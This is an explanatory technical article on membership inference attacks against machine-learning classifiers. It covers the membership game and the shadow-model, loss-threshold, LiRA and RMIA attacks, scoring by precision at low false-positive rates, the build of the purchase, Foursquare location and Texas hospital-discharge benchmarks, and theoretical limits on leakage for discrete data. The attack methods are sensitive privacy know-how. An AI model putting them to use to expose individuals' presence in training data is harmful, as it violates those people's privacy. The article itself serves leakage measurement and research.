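# Membership inference on purchase, location and hospital-discharge records, compared with image benchmarks

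## What membership inference is and how leakage is scored

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a machine-learning model's training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on its past patients' records to predict which procedure a new patient will probably need from her age, diagnoses and other details. The hospital keeps the records private but lets outsiders query the model. An insurer that has the same details about one woman, perhaps from a claim form, can enter them and look at the response. Models often respond a little differently to records they were trained on, so the response may reveal that her record was in the training data, which the hospital never meant to disclose.

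What the insurer has learned depends on who else is in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes a model trained only on patients with one disease, for instance to find the right dose of a drug. Everyone in that training set has the disease, so membership reveals the diagnosis. *SoK* (Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on tables, gives the example of a cancer-prediction model. Membership is weaker evidence of cancer in that case, because such a model normally needs records of healthy people too. With a general hospital model, membership shows only that the woman was once a patient there.

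The seriousness of membership inference is disputed. The American standards body NIST and the British data regulator ICO both count it as a possible breach of the confidentiality of training data. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) argues that the danger is overstated because a training set is usually a sample. Several people in the wider population may share the details that the attacker knows, so the target can plausibly deny that the record is hers. If the training set covers the whole population, she cannot deny it, but then everyone is a member and the attacker learns nothing from the attack. This argument is strongest when the attacker hopes to fill in a missing diagnosis and weaker when the training data come from, say, an addiction clinic, where the paper accepts that revealing membership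 alone can violate privacy.

Any useful model reveals things about people who are not in its training data. If a model learns a link between visible traits and a genetic disease, anyone can apply that link to a stranger. Shokri and colleagues excluded this kind of inference because no developer could prevent it and still have a useful model. They asked instead what a model reveals about its training records beyond what it reveals about everybody else. This narrower question made membership inference useful for measuring leakage as well as for attacking models, and most people who run it today do so to find out how much their own models leak.

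### The membership game

Researchers define membership inference as a game between a challenger and an attacker. The version below follows *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), which adapted it from earlier work.

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some population of records and trains a model on it. This is the target model.
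2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads she picks a record from the training set (a member). On tails she draws a fresh record from the same population that is not in the training set (a non-member).
3. She gives the attacker the record, its correct label, and the ability to query the target model.
4. The attacker, who may also draw other records from the population, answers "member" or "non-member", and wins if the answer matches the coin.

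Two rates describe how well an attacker does over many rounds. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker calls members. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. Nearly every attack produces a score for each record and compares it with a threshold, so a stricter threshold lowers both rates.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2018) draws the tails record from the whole population, members included, so that the attacker gains nothing from background knowledge of which records were likely to be in the sample. A "fresh" record is therefore occasionally a member, and even the best possible attacker scores slightly below perfect. Yeom and colleagues judged this effect negligible in practice, and for photographs it surely is. It can matter more in a short table of yes/no answers,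 where two people can have identical rows.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. The target models here are mostly classifiers, which sort records into a fixed list of classes, such as a hundred hospital procedures. For each record, a classifier computes a confidence vector, which gives each class a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. The class with the highest number is the predicted label. Some services return only that label, while others return the whole vector or the raw scores (logits) from which the model computes it. An attacker with a copy of the model can also inspect its internals, including its parameters and the gradients used in training. Researchers traditionally call access to only the outputs "black-box" and access to the internals "white-box". Since anyone with the internals can also run every black-box attack, Pêra and colleagues prefer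 to sort attacks by the least access each one needs.

All four attacks described next use the model's confidences. The shadow-model classifier takes in the whole vector, while the other three need little more than p, the confidence the model assigns to the record's correct class. The loss, which training pushes down, is −log p. It is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. Using so little information weakens an attack less than one might expect, because the best possible attack depends on the model only through the loss. Sablayrolles and colleagues proved this in 2019, and *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (Brännvall, 2026) builds on their proof.

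### Four attacks

Training lowers a model's loss on members, so a low loss hints at membership. Yeom and colleagues analyzed an attacker who assumes that the loss never exceeds some bound B, queries the model once, and answers "non-member" with probability equal to the loss divided by B. They proved that this attacker's advantage (TPR minus FPR) equals the model's average generalization error divided by B, where the generalization error is the expected loss on new records minus the expected loss on training records. If the loss is 0 for a correct classification and 1 for an incorrect one, B is 1 and the attacker labels a record a member exactly when the model classifies it correctly. The advantage is then the generalization gap, the model's accuracy on training records minus its accuracy on new ones. For example, if a model is right on every training record and on 92% of new ones, the attacker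 identifies all the members but also labels 92% of non-members as members, for an advantage of 8 percentage points.

Later work mostly uses a simpler version, which sets one loss threshold for all records and labels every record below it a member. It needs no extra models and only one query per record.

Yeom and colleagues also showed that a large gap is sufficient but not necessary for leakage. They designed a training procedure that adds, for each real record, a few artificial ones computed from it with a secret key. The resulting model predicts about as well as an ordinary one, but anyone with the key can recompute the artificial records for a given person and check whether the model has learned them. No honest developer would train a model this way, but the construction shows that a small gap does not guarantee that a model is safe.

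**The shadow-model classifier.** Shokri and colleagues trained attack classifiers on the outputs of shadow models, which some papers call reference models. A shadow model is one that the attacker trains to imitate the target, knowing which records went into it. The attacker trains several, each on data resembling the target's. The attacker then queries each shadow model with its own training records, labelling the resulting confidence vectors "in", and with an equal number of records not used to train it, labelling those "out". The attacker uses these labelled vectors to train a separate attack classifier for each class. To attack a real record, the attacker queries the target with it and feeds the resulting vector to the attack classifier for that record's class.

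The method needs data similar to the target's, which are easier for an attacker to get when the records consist of yes/no features. Shokri and colleagues describe one way to generate such data using only the target model. The search starts from a random record, flips a few of its binary features, keeps the change if the target's confidence in a chosen class does not fall, and repeats until the target classifies the record with high confidence. They warned that the search may fail on high-resolution images, where the space of possible inputs is too large to explore. Another of their methods draws each feature independently according to its overall frequency in the population, so an attacker who knows only how many shoppers buy each product could build a training set.

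**LiRA.** A single rule for all records, or for all records of a class, ignores how much records differ in difficulty. A model assigns high confidence to easy records whether or not it trained on them, but it gets some unusual records right only if it trained on them. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues therefore compares the target model's confidence on a record with other models' confidence on the same record.

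In the online form of the attack, the attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the record in the training data and half without, and notes the confidence p that each assigns to the correct class. Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, which makes them awkward to model, so the attacker converts each one with the logit function:

φ(p) = log( p / (1 − p) )

A confidence of 0.9 becomes about 2.2, and 0.999 becomes about 6.9. On this scale the values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one Gaussian to the values from the models trained with the record and another to the values from the models trained without it. The attacker then converts the target's confidence in the same way. The score is the height of the "with" curve at that point divided by the height of the "without" curve. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test catches more members at a given false positive rate,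 provided the two curves are right.

An invented example shows why this beats a fixed threshold. Suppose the target model gives two patients' correct classes the same confidence, 99.6%, or 5.5 on the logit scale. A loss threshold would treat the two patients identically. The first patient's case is unusual. Shadow models trained with her record average 6 and those trained without it average 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Her likelihood ratio is about 20, which is strong evidence of membership. The second patient's case is routine. Models trained with his record also average 6, but those trained without it average 5.5, again with a standard deviation of 1. His ratio is about 0.9, which is no evidence of membership.

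Online LiRA takes a lot of compute because the attacker must train new models after choosing whom to attack. The offline form skips the models trained with the record. It fits only the "without" curve and estimates how often a non-member would reach a confidence as high as the one observed. For the first patient, that rate is about 0.6%. This suggests she is a member, but an attacker who tolerates only one false alarm per thousand non-members would not label her as one.

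Carlini and colleagues added the components of their attack one at a time on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and measured the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. A plain loss threshold identified 0.0% of members. Setting a separate threshold for each record raised that to 1.7%, adding the logit scale raised it to 1.9%, and adding the Gaussians raised it to 5.6%. Also querying the target with flipped and shifted copies of each photograph raised it to 8.4%. This last step relies on the target having trained on such copies, and purchase records have no obvious equivalent of a flipped image.

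**RMIA.** The Robust Membership Inference Attack is an effort to get similar power from far fewer shadow models. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, replaced the question "was this record in the training set or not?" with a long series of smaller ones: was it this record, or that other one? The attacker first divides the target's confidence on the record x by the average confidence that the shadow models assign to it. The quotient measures how much better the target does on the record than comparable models do. Next the attacker draws many random records z from the population and computes the same quotient for each. The record x beats z if

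[ p_target(x) / p_average(x) ] ÷ [ p_target(z) / p_average(z) ] ≥ γ

where γ is a threshold of 1 or a little more. The final score is the share of the z records that x beats, and the attacker says "member" if the share reaches a second threshold, β.

Suppose the target's confidence on a patient's record is 0.95 and the shadow models average 0.76, a quotient of 1.25. For a random comparison record, the target's confidence is 0.90 and the shadow average is 0.88, a quotient of about 1.02, so the patient's is higher. If the patient's quotient is higher in 990 of 1,000 such comparisons, her score is 0.99. With γ set to 1, the expected false positive rate is 1 − β, so an attacker who flags scores of at least β = 0.99 should wrongly flag about 1% of non-members. In RMIA's offline form, the attacker averages only over shadow models trained without the record, then scales the average up because training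 on a record usually raises a model's confidence in it.

LiRA estimates four numbers for every record, a mean and a spread for each curve, while RMIA estimates one average. With eight shadow models, LiRA has only about four observations per curve. Brännvall showed that both attacks belong to a single family of likelihood-ratio tests, with RMIA (at γ = 1) as the simplest member and LiRA as the most elaborate. He tested the family on twelve combinations of data and model, six of them tabular. The simpler attacks did better up to around 32 to 64 shadow models, and the more elaborate ones did better beyond that. However, Zarifzadeh and colleagues had reported RMIA ahead even with 254 models, on CIFAR-10 for example, so the question is not quite settled. Brännvall's use of RMIA in its simplest form may explain part of the disagreement.

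Newer attacks mostly try to reduce the computation further. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes an attack by Galichin and colleagues that trains the shadow models to copy the target's outputs, so that they resemble it more closely, though this training still takes the largest share of the computation. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) calls LiRA the primary benchmark for modern methods.

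### Why average scores mislead

Early papers mostly scored attacks by balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers when half the candidates are members. Many other papers report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gets 50% on either measure. Both average over all records and give equal weight to spotting members and spotting non-members.

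Carlini and colleagues illustrated the problem with balanced accuracy using two hypothetical attacks. One determines with certainty whether each of a known 0.1% of people was in the training data, and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any person. Both have the same balanced accuracy, although the first exposes one person in a thousand and the second is useless.

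On a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy, the loss threshold reached a balanced accuracy of 59.4%, but at an FPR of 0.1% it caught 0.0% of the members, less than the 0.1% that random flagging would catch. Carlini and colleagues found that only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, were in fact members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the attack's balanced accuracy came from recognizing images the model had not trained on. It fails to identify members reliably because many easy photographs have a tiny loss even though they were never in the training set, the problem that motivated LiRA. On the same task, LiRA's balanced accuracy was 63.8%, only about four points higher, but it caught 8.4% of members at the same FPR.

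AUC can rank attacks in the wrong order. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez et al., 2026) repeats attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 model and reports an AUC of 60.0% for a global threshold and 55.6% for offline LiRA. At an FPR of 0.1%, however, the threshold caught 0.1% of members, which is no better than chance, while offline LiRA caught 3.3%.

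For this reason most recent work reports the TPR at a fixed, low FPR, typically 0.1% or 0.001%. The size of the dataset limits how low an FPR can be measured. If half of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images serve as non-members, an FPR of 0.001% corresponds to a third of an image, so in practice it means no false positives. One of the standard tables, which records places people visited, covers only 5,010 people. With half of them as non-members, an FPR of 0.1% is two or three people, so a single record misclassified by chance changes the result a good deal.

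### From rates to precision

A low FPR still does not settle whether to believe an attacker who says "member". For that one needs the precision, the share of flagged records that really are members, and precision depends on the prior, the share of candidates who are members before anyone runs an attack:

precision = (prior × TPR) / (prior × TPR + (1 − prior) × FPR)

An attack with a TPR of 5% and an FPR of 0.1%, run on 100,000 candidates of whom half are members, flags 2,500 members and 50 non-members, a precision of about 98%. If only 1,000 of the candidates are members, a prior of 1%, the same attack on the same model flags 50 members and 99 non-members, and its precision falls to about 34%.

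Nearly all the benchmark experiments use a prior of 50%. Shokri and colleagues chose equal numbers of members and non-members to maximize the attacker's uncertainty, and the precision figures in their paper hold only for that mix. Jebreel and colleagues propose testing at a prior of 10% and requiring at least 95% precision, the point at which they think a person can no longer plausibly deny membership. The attack in the example fails this test because its precision at a 10% prior is about 85%. To pass at a prior of 1%, it would need to keep its 5% TPR while cutting its FPR to under 0.003%.

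An outside attacker also has to set a threshold that gives the intended FPR without knowing which records are members. Researchers commonly choose the threshold from the target model's scores on known members and non-members, which an outsider does not have. Jebreel and Sánchez had the attacker choose it from shadow models instead, and attacked CIFAR-10 models trained with several standard measures against overfitting. The attacker aimed for an FPR of 0.001% and got 0.033% on average, with wide variation between targets. Online LiRA's average precision was 91% at a prior of 10% and 67% at a prior of 1%, compared with 100% at every prior when thresholds came from the target itself.

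The right prior depends on what the attacker already knows. If the hospital trained its model on half of its past patients, and the insurer knows that the woman was a past patient, the prior is 50% and a flag is almost certainly correct, but the insurer already knew about her stay. If the insurer knows only that she lives in the same city, the prior may be well below 1%, and a flag from the same attack is more likely to be wrong than right.

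## How the purchase, location and hospital tables were made

Much of the evidence on membership inference in tables comes from three datasets that Shokri and colleagues built for their 2016 paper. They reduced records of shopping, phone check-ins and hospital stays to tables in which every entry is 0 or 1. Later researchers have mostly reused these tables instead of the original records, so the team's choices still affect results published today.

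### Purchases

The purchase table comes from a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. Entrants had to work out good coupon offers for shoppers, using a year of each shopper's transactions. Each transaction record includes the product, store chain, quantity and date, among other details.

Shokri and colleagues kept 600 products and gave each shopper a row of 600 columns, with a 1 for each product the shopper bought during the year and a 0 for the rest. The table omits quantities, dates, stores and which products a shopper bought together, so someone who bought milk every week has the same 1 in the milk column as someone who bought a single carton.

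The finished table has 197,324 rows. The 2016 paper describes the Kaggle data as covering "several thousand individuals", and later papers have copied the phrase. But the paper also states that each row is one shopper, and if so, the number of shoppers would have to be close to 200,000.

The coupon contest did not supply class labels, so the team ran a clustering algorithm, which groups similar records, and treated each group as a class representing a "purchase style". They did this with 2, 10, 20, 50 and 100 groups, so Purchase-20 and Purchase-100 contain the same kind of row with different labels. Most papers use Purchase-100, whose classes vary widely in size. An even split of the 10,000 records that trained the target model would put 100 in each class, but some classes had fewer than 30.

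### Locations

The location table comes from Foursquare, a social network whose users "check in" on their phones at the places they visit. Shokri and colleagues started with 1,136,481 check-ins made in the Bangkok area between April 2012 and September 2013, by 11,592 users at 119,744 venues. They kept only venues with at least 100 visits and users with at least 25 check-ins, which left 5,010 users. The venue rule must have removed at least nine in ten venues, since 1.14 million check-ins could give at most about 11,400 venues 100 visits each. The table therefore leaves out occasional users and most rarely visited places, although a visit to an obscure place might reveal more about a person than a visit to a shopping mall.

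The team then divided the map into squares 500 metres on a side, 318 of which had at least one check-in. Every venue also has one of 128 types, such as Indian restaurant or fast food. A user's row has 446 columns, one for each of these squares and types, and a 1 means that the user checked in at least once in that square or at that type of venue. If a woman checks in at an Indian restaurant near her office every Friday and once at a burger place near her home, her row has a 1 for each of the two squares and each of the two types. The row does not show how often she went, on which days, or which square the restaurant was in.

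As with the purchases, the labels come from clustering. There are 30 groups, which the paper calls geosocial types.

The paper gives the size of the target model's training set as 1,600 of these rows where it describes the data, and 1,200 where it describes the experiments. Only the smaller figure fits the rest of the design. Every model had a test set as large as its training set, and the target shared no records with the shadow models, although the shadow models could share records with each other. The target and one shadow model therefore need four separate sets of rows. The table has 5,010 rows, enough for four sets of 1,200 (4,800) but not four sets of 1,600 (6,400).

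### Hospital stays

The hospital table comes from the Texas Department of State Health Services' *Hospital Discharge Data Public Use Data File*, a collection of inpatient records that anyone may download after accepting its terms. The files give patients' demographics, diagnoses, procedures and billing information. Shokri and colleagues used the files for 2006 to 2009, which cover between 514 and 523 hospitals in each quarter.

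The 2016 team built the hospital table from four groups of attributes: the external cause of an injury (such as drug misuse), the diagnoses, the procedures, and general details such as age, gender, race, hospital and length of stay. They limited the table to the 100 most frequent procedures, which gave 67,330 records with 6,170 binary features. The classifier predicts a patient's main procedure from everything except the secondary procedures.

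The table is so wide because a yes/no format normally needs a separate column for each value an attribute can take. Hospital ID alone could fill about 500 columns. The paper does not describe the conversion, but the usual method discards the order of ages and lengths of stay. When age is stored as a number, 71 is closer to 70 than to 20. When each age has its own column, a model has to learn from the data that neighbouring ages behave alike.

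Each row in the hospital table describes one hospital stay, although *RelaxLoss* (2022), a paper on defending against membership inference, refers to the records of 67,330 patients. A patient admitted twice could therefore have one stay among the members and another among the non-members. An attacker who flagged the non-member stay would be right that the patient was in the training data, but the usual scoring would count the flag as a false positive.

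The Texas Department of State Health Services has warned that its hospital-discharge data for the second quarter of 2009 accidentally repeat some discharges from the first quarter, and it published a list of the copies to delete. The 2016 paper does not mention duplicates, so it is unclear whether any are in the benchmark.

Under the terms of use, users agree not to identify patients, link a stay with identifiable records from elsewhere, or pass individual records to people outside their organization without written approval. Releasing data in violation of the law, knowingly or through negligence, can bring a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and is a state jail felony. A researcher may therefore test whether a row was in a training set but may not identify the patient.

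### Computed labels and recorded ones

In the purchase and location tables, a clustering algorithm produced the labels from the same columns that the model receives as input. The model has to learn the boundaries between clusters, and because nothing outside a row affects its label, it can become very accurate with enough training records. A neural network that Shokri's team trained on 10,000 purchase records classified 67% of new shoppers correctly. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues reached 94.9% with a fully connected network trained on nearly 100,000 records, about half of the table. Their network and training recipe also differed, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement.

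The label in the Texas table is the procedure a patient had. That choice depends on many things a discharge record leaves out, such as what a scan showed or what the patient wanted. Two patients with identical rows can have had different procedures, and no model could get both right from the rows alone. Using 10,000 training records for each task, Google's machine-learning service classified about 66% of new shoppers correctly but only 52% of new hospital stays.

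If a patient's procedure is unusual for someone with her details, a model is unlikely to predict it confidently unless it has memorized her record, so a confident prediction suggests that her record was in the training data. The purchase table has no labels that conflict with the rest of the row in this way, but it still has hard cases, such as shoppers near the boundary between two groups or in a group with few examples.

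Later papers often blur the distinction between the Texas classes, which are procedures, and classes made by clustering. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, who obtained the processed tables from the 2016 team, wrote in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization* (2018) that the Texas records "are clustered into 100 classes". They used the same phrase for the photographs in CIFAR-100, so they probably meant only that the records are sorted into classes. *A Cautionary Tale* (2023), which used the same processed version, describes the 6,170 columns as showing which of the 100 most common procedures a patient underwent, and the classes as clusters computed from those columns. If that were true, the inputs would already contain the answer. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the task as predicting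 a diagnosis. The original description, in which the class is the main procedure, is more reliable because it comes from the people who built the table.

### Adult, Texas-100X and other versions

Shokri and colleagues also used Adult, or Census Income, a standard dataset from the public UCI Machine Learning Repository. It describes 48,842 people by 14 attributes, including age, education, marital status, occupation, working hours and native country. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, so there are only two classes. Ages and working hours remain numbers.

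Even this table differs from paper to paper. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (2025) dropped the rows with missing values, leaving 45,222 rows, and merged the marital status categories into "married" and "single". Pêra and colleagues list 29,096 rows and 13 attributes. They also used a version of Purchase-20 with 48,446 rows, about a quarter of the original number.

The main successor to the hospital table is Texas-100X. Jayaraman and Evans made it for *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022), which studies attacks where someone who knows most of a record tries to infer a missing part, such as a patient's ethnicity. The original Texas table was unsuitable because its columns are anonymous, so researchers can't tell which ones hold ethnicity.

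Jayaraman and Evans therefore returned to the state's files and built a new table from those for 2006. It has 925,128 stays at 441 hospitals and keeps ten attributes under their own names. These are age, gender, race, ethnicity, length of stay, type of admission, source of admission, admitting diagnosis, patient status and charges. The label is again one of 100 procedures. The file also includes a hospital ID, which is used only to draw samples and examine demographics, not to train models. Jayaraman's *Texas-100X*, the page that distributes the table, reports a baseline in which a small neural network trained on 50,000 stays predicted the procedure correctly for 61% of them and 46% of new ones.

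Texas-100X has nearly fourteen times as many rows as Texas-100, but only ten columns instead of more than six thousand. It records a patient's diagnosis on admission as a single entry with many possible values, and it omits the external cause of injury. If one year of files can supply the 925,128 stays in Texas-100X, the four years used for Texas-100 should have supplied far more than 67,330. The 2016 paper does not explain the smaller number, but the team may have taken a sample or applied a filter without reporting it.

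Researchers now use Texas-100X for several kinds of privacy test. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* treats a patient's sex as the attribute to guess. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) uses it to study synthetic data, which are artificial records that stand in for real ones. The same paper uses a teaching file from the 2011 census of England and Wales, with 569,741 people and 17 attributes. These attributes are all categorical, so the file has only discrete features, like the purchase table, but its size and shape are much closer to what a government office or company might keep.

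### The tables beside image benchmarks

Membership inference papers often test the same attack on tables and on small images. CIFAR-10 photographs measure 32 by 32 pixels, with three brightness values per pixel, so each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-100 has the same format and number of images, but in 100 classes of 600 instead of ten classes of 6,000. MNIST contains 70,000 handwritten digits, which the 2016 team also formatted at 32 by 32 pixels.

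| Dataset | Records | Features | Classes | Usual training size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 | 197,324 | 600 binary | 100 clusters | 10,000; about 98,700 in LiRA tests |
| Location | 5,010 | 446 binary | 30 clusters | 1,200 (also given as 1,600) |
| Texas-100 | 67,330 | 6,170 binary | 100 procedures | 10,000 |
| Texas-100X | 925,128 | 10 mixed | 100 procedures | 50,000 in the baseline |
| Adult | 48,842 | 14 mixed | 2 income groups | 10,000; 35,222 in one recent study |
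| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 3,072 numerical | 10 | 2,500 to 15,000 in 2016; about half the images in LiRA tests |
| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 | 3,072 numerical | 100 | 4,600 to 29,540 in 2016; about half the images in LiRA tests |
| MNIST | 70,000 | 1,024 numerical | 10 digits | 10,000 |

The number of training records per class varies more than the sizes of the datasets suggest. With the usual 10,000 training records, Purchase-100 and Texas-100 average 100 records per class, and Adult averages 5,000. The location table averages 40 per class, and a CIFAR-10 model trained on 15,000 photographs has 1,500.

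Shokri and colleagues found that models with more classes generally leaked more, as did classes with fewer training records. Comparing Purchase-100 with CIFAR-10 therefore mixes the effect of yes/no features with the effects of having ten times as many classes and fewer examples of each. CIFAR-100 is a fairer comparison for the purchase and hospital tables because it also has 100 classes, although its classes are all the same size and those of the purchase table are not.

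### The dispute over their worth

Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA on the purchase and Texas tables when they introduced it, but put the results in an appendix. They considered both datasets too simple to support general lessons and encouraged other researchers not to use them. They thought it more important for a dataset to reveal something interesting about how models learn than to concern a private subject. Their advice does not imply that models trained on simple data are safe, since LiRA identified a larger share of members on Texas than on CIFAR-10.

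Pêra and colleagues raise nearly the opposite objection, that papers on membership inference concentrate on tables with "hundreds of labels", which need complex models and make results for tabular data unreliable. "Hundreds" is an exaggeration for the datasets here, none of which has more than 100 classes, but the complaint is still fair, judging by the tables they chose for their own tests. Six of the nine have only two or three classes, and all but the two from the 2016 paper's purchase and location data have between 13 and 38 features. They include records of patients with cirrhosis and gallstones, and of students who may drop out. A hospital department or a school is much more likely to hold a table like these than one with 6,170 yes/no columns.

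The two criticisms are compatible because they concern different uses of the purchase table. Carlini and colleagues wanted to know how machine-learning models memorize data in general, and the table is an easy problem compared with photographs. It is also too elaborate to show how much risk an ordinary table carries, which is what Pêra and colleagues wanted to know.

The clustered labels are another reason for doubt, because a retailer that has already grouped shoppers by what they buy could assign a new shopper to the nearest group without training a classifier. Few companies would therefore need a classifier like the target model in these experiments. This objection does not apply to Texas-100, where predicting a procedure is a plausible use of hospital data.

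The usual defence of the tables is that they hold sensitive information. This is a weak reason to use them for measuring leakage, because a model receives only zeros and ones and would leak just as much if the columns described something harmless. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* studies unlearning, which means removing a record's influence from a trained model, for example after a patient asks for deletion. It calls Texas-100 a standard benchmark for privacy research because the table holds information such as surgical procedures, and adds that its many features make patients' records highly distinctive. Distinctiveness is a better reason than sensitivity, since it could affect how easily an attacker recognizes a record. The paper makes the same point about purchases more cautiously, describing individual patterns as "potentially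 unique".

Another argument for using these tables is that researchers have tested attacks and defences on them for ten years, so a new method tested on the same data is easier to compare with older ones. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues repeat the criticism that Purchase-100 is too simple to represent realistic risk, but still include it "for completeness" alongside CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a collection of traffic-sign photographs.

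However, papers that use the same table may split it differently. *NeuGuard* (2022), another paper on defences, trained on 10,000 Texas records and tested on the other 57,330, following earlier work. *RelaxLoss* split the table into parts of 13,466 and counted 6,169 features instead of 6,170. Training sizes differ even more for Purchase-100, where the LiRA tests use almost ten times as many training records as the 2016 experiments did. Results for two Purchase-100 models may not be comparable unless both were trained on similar amounts of data.

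The tables are also worth keeping because every feature in them takes only two values. The smallest possible change to a purchase record is to add or remove a whole product, whereas a photograph consists of thousands of numbers that can each change by a small amount. Testing whether this difference affects leakage requires tables of this kind, even if their classes are artificial.

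## What theory says about discrete data

An experiment on purchase or hospital records tests only particular attacks, and a model that withstands them may still be vulnerable to a better one. Theorists instead ask how well any attack could do, given the kind of data and the number of training records. For tables of yes/no features, *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida, 2023) gives the most direct answer. It treats continuous and discrete data separately and reaches nearly opposite results for the two.

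### The best possible attack

Aubinais and colleagues assume a powerful attacker who sees the model's parameters and knows both the training method and the exact make-up of the population. They compare two probability distributions, one for the trained model paired with a random record from its own training set, and one for the trained model paired with a fresh record from the population. If the distributions are identical, no attack can tell members from non-members. If they do not overlap at all, some attack is always right.

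The distance between these two distributions, Δ, runs from 0 to 1 and limits how accurate any attack can be. With a prior of 50% and equal weight on both kinds of error, Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Each attack corresponds to one event, the set of pairs it labels "member", so Δ is the largest advantage (TPR minus FPR) any attack can reach. If Δ is 0.125, the best attack is right 56.25% of the time.

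Δ describes a training method rather than a particular model, because it averages over all the training sets the method might receive. Computing Δ for a single fixed training set would be uninformative, since an attack that already contains the list of members never errs. Δ also averages over people, so it can be small even when a few people are fully exposed.

### Overfitting on continuous labels

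A model that predicts a number, such as the exact cost of a hospital stay, can be trained until its loss on the training records is almost zero. Its predictions then match those records' costs almost perfectly. A new patient's cost includes random variation that the model could not have learned, so it is very unlikely to match the prediction to many decimal places. An attacker who flags every record with a near-zero loss is therefore almost always right. Aubinais and colleagues proved that Δ approaches 1 in this setting as the training loss approaches 0. In their simulation, a small neural network fitted 1,000 noisy points until every one had a loss below one millionth. Almost no new points had a loss that low.

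With continuous data, this exposure also depends on how many coefficients the model has relative to the number of training records. Ordinary linear regression with more coefficients than records can fit every record exactly, and Δ is then 1. When records outnumber coefficients, the fitted model depends on averages over many people, and Δ shrinks towards 0 as the training set grows.

The result does not carry over to most classifiers. A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so it can assign the right one a probability near 1 even for a record outside its training data, as CIFAR-10 models do for easy photographs. The paper includes one result for classification, which covers two-layer networks with high-dimensional inputs. But it guarantees nothing unless the inputs have more than about 160,000 dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072.

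### When records repeat

For discrete data, assume that there are K possible records and that record k makes up a share p_k of the population. A record here includes its label, so two patients with identical details but different procedures count as different records.

The leakiest method is one whose output lets the attacker work out what share of the training set each possible record makes up. The attacker then labels a record "member" if it is more common in the training set than in the population. Aubinais and colleagues proved that the advantage of this attack, and so the highest Δ that any training method can produce, is

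Δ_worst = ½ × the sum over k of E| B_k / n − p_k |

where n is the number of training records, B_k is how many of them are copies of record k, and E denotes the average over random training sets.

The formula gives a small value when many people share the same record. Suppose the training set has ten identical rows for women in their sixties from one region who had the same operation. Removing one leaves nine, and the model barely changes. An attacker who could count the rows would still learn little about any one woman, because a random training set of the same size would contain about ten such rows whether or not she was in it.

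Chance makes the share B_k / n vary around p_k with a standard deviation of √(p_k(1 − p_k)/n). Adding up the part that does not depend on n gives the paper's measure of how diverse the population is:

C_K(P) = the sum over k of √( p_k (1 − p_k) )

The constant is 0 if everybody has the same record, and reaches its maximum, √(K − 1), when all K records are equally common. If there are at least five training records and each possible record has an expected count above one, then

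0.29 × C_K(P) / √n ≤ Δ_worst ≤ 0.44 × C_K(P) / √n

When some records are rarer than that, the lower limit no longer applies, but the upper limit still holds with 0.5 in place of 0.44. In both cases, quadrupling the data halves the limit.

### From 1,000 possible records to 2^600

A table with a patient's sex, one of ten age bands, one of ten regions and one of five procedure groups has 2 × 10 × 10 × 5 = 1,000 possible records. If all of them are equally common and a hospital trains a model on 10,000 of its patients, each term in C_K(P) is √(0.001 × 0.999), or about 0.0316, so the constant is about 31.6. Dividing by √10,000 = 100 gives 0.316, which puts Δ_worst between 0.092 and 0.139. The exact formula gives 0.125.

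Even if the model reveals how often every row occurs, the best attack, which flags rows with more than the expected ten copies, catches about 54% of members and wrongly flags about 42% of non-members. A stricter threshold does no better in practice, since flagging only rows with at least 22 copies catches about 0.16% of members and wrongly flags about 0.07% of non-members.

If a table has 600 yes/no columns, like the purchase table, and each entry is an independent coin toss, there are 2^600 possible records and C_K(P) is about 2^300, or 2 × 10^90. The upper limit on Δ is then about 10^88, which is uninformative because Δ cannot exceed 1. The exact formula gives a value negligibly different from 1. A method that stored its training rows would expose everyone in the training data, because a fresh row would practically never match a stored one.

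The same calculation for other numbers of equally common records, always with 10,000 training records, shows where the protection ends:

| Possible records | Average copies in the training set | Upper limit, C_K(P) / (2√n) | Exact worst-case advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.125 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 1.6 (no limit) | 0.90 |
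| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 5 (no limit) | 0.99 |
| 2^600 | almost 0 | 10^88 (no limit) | almost 1 |

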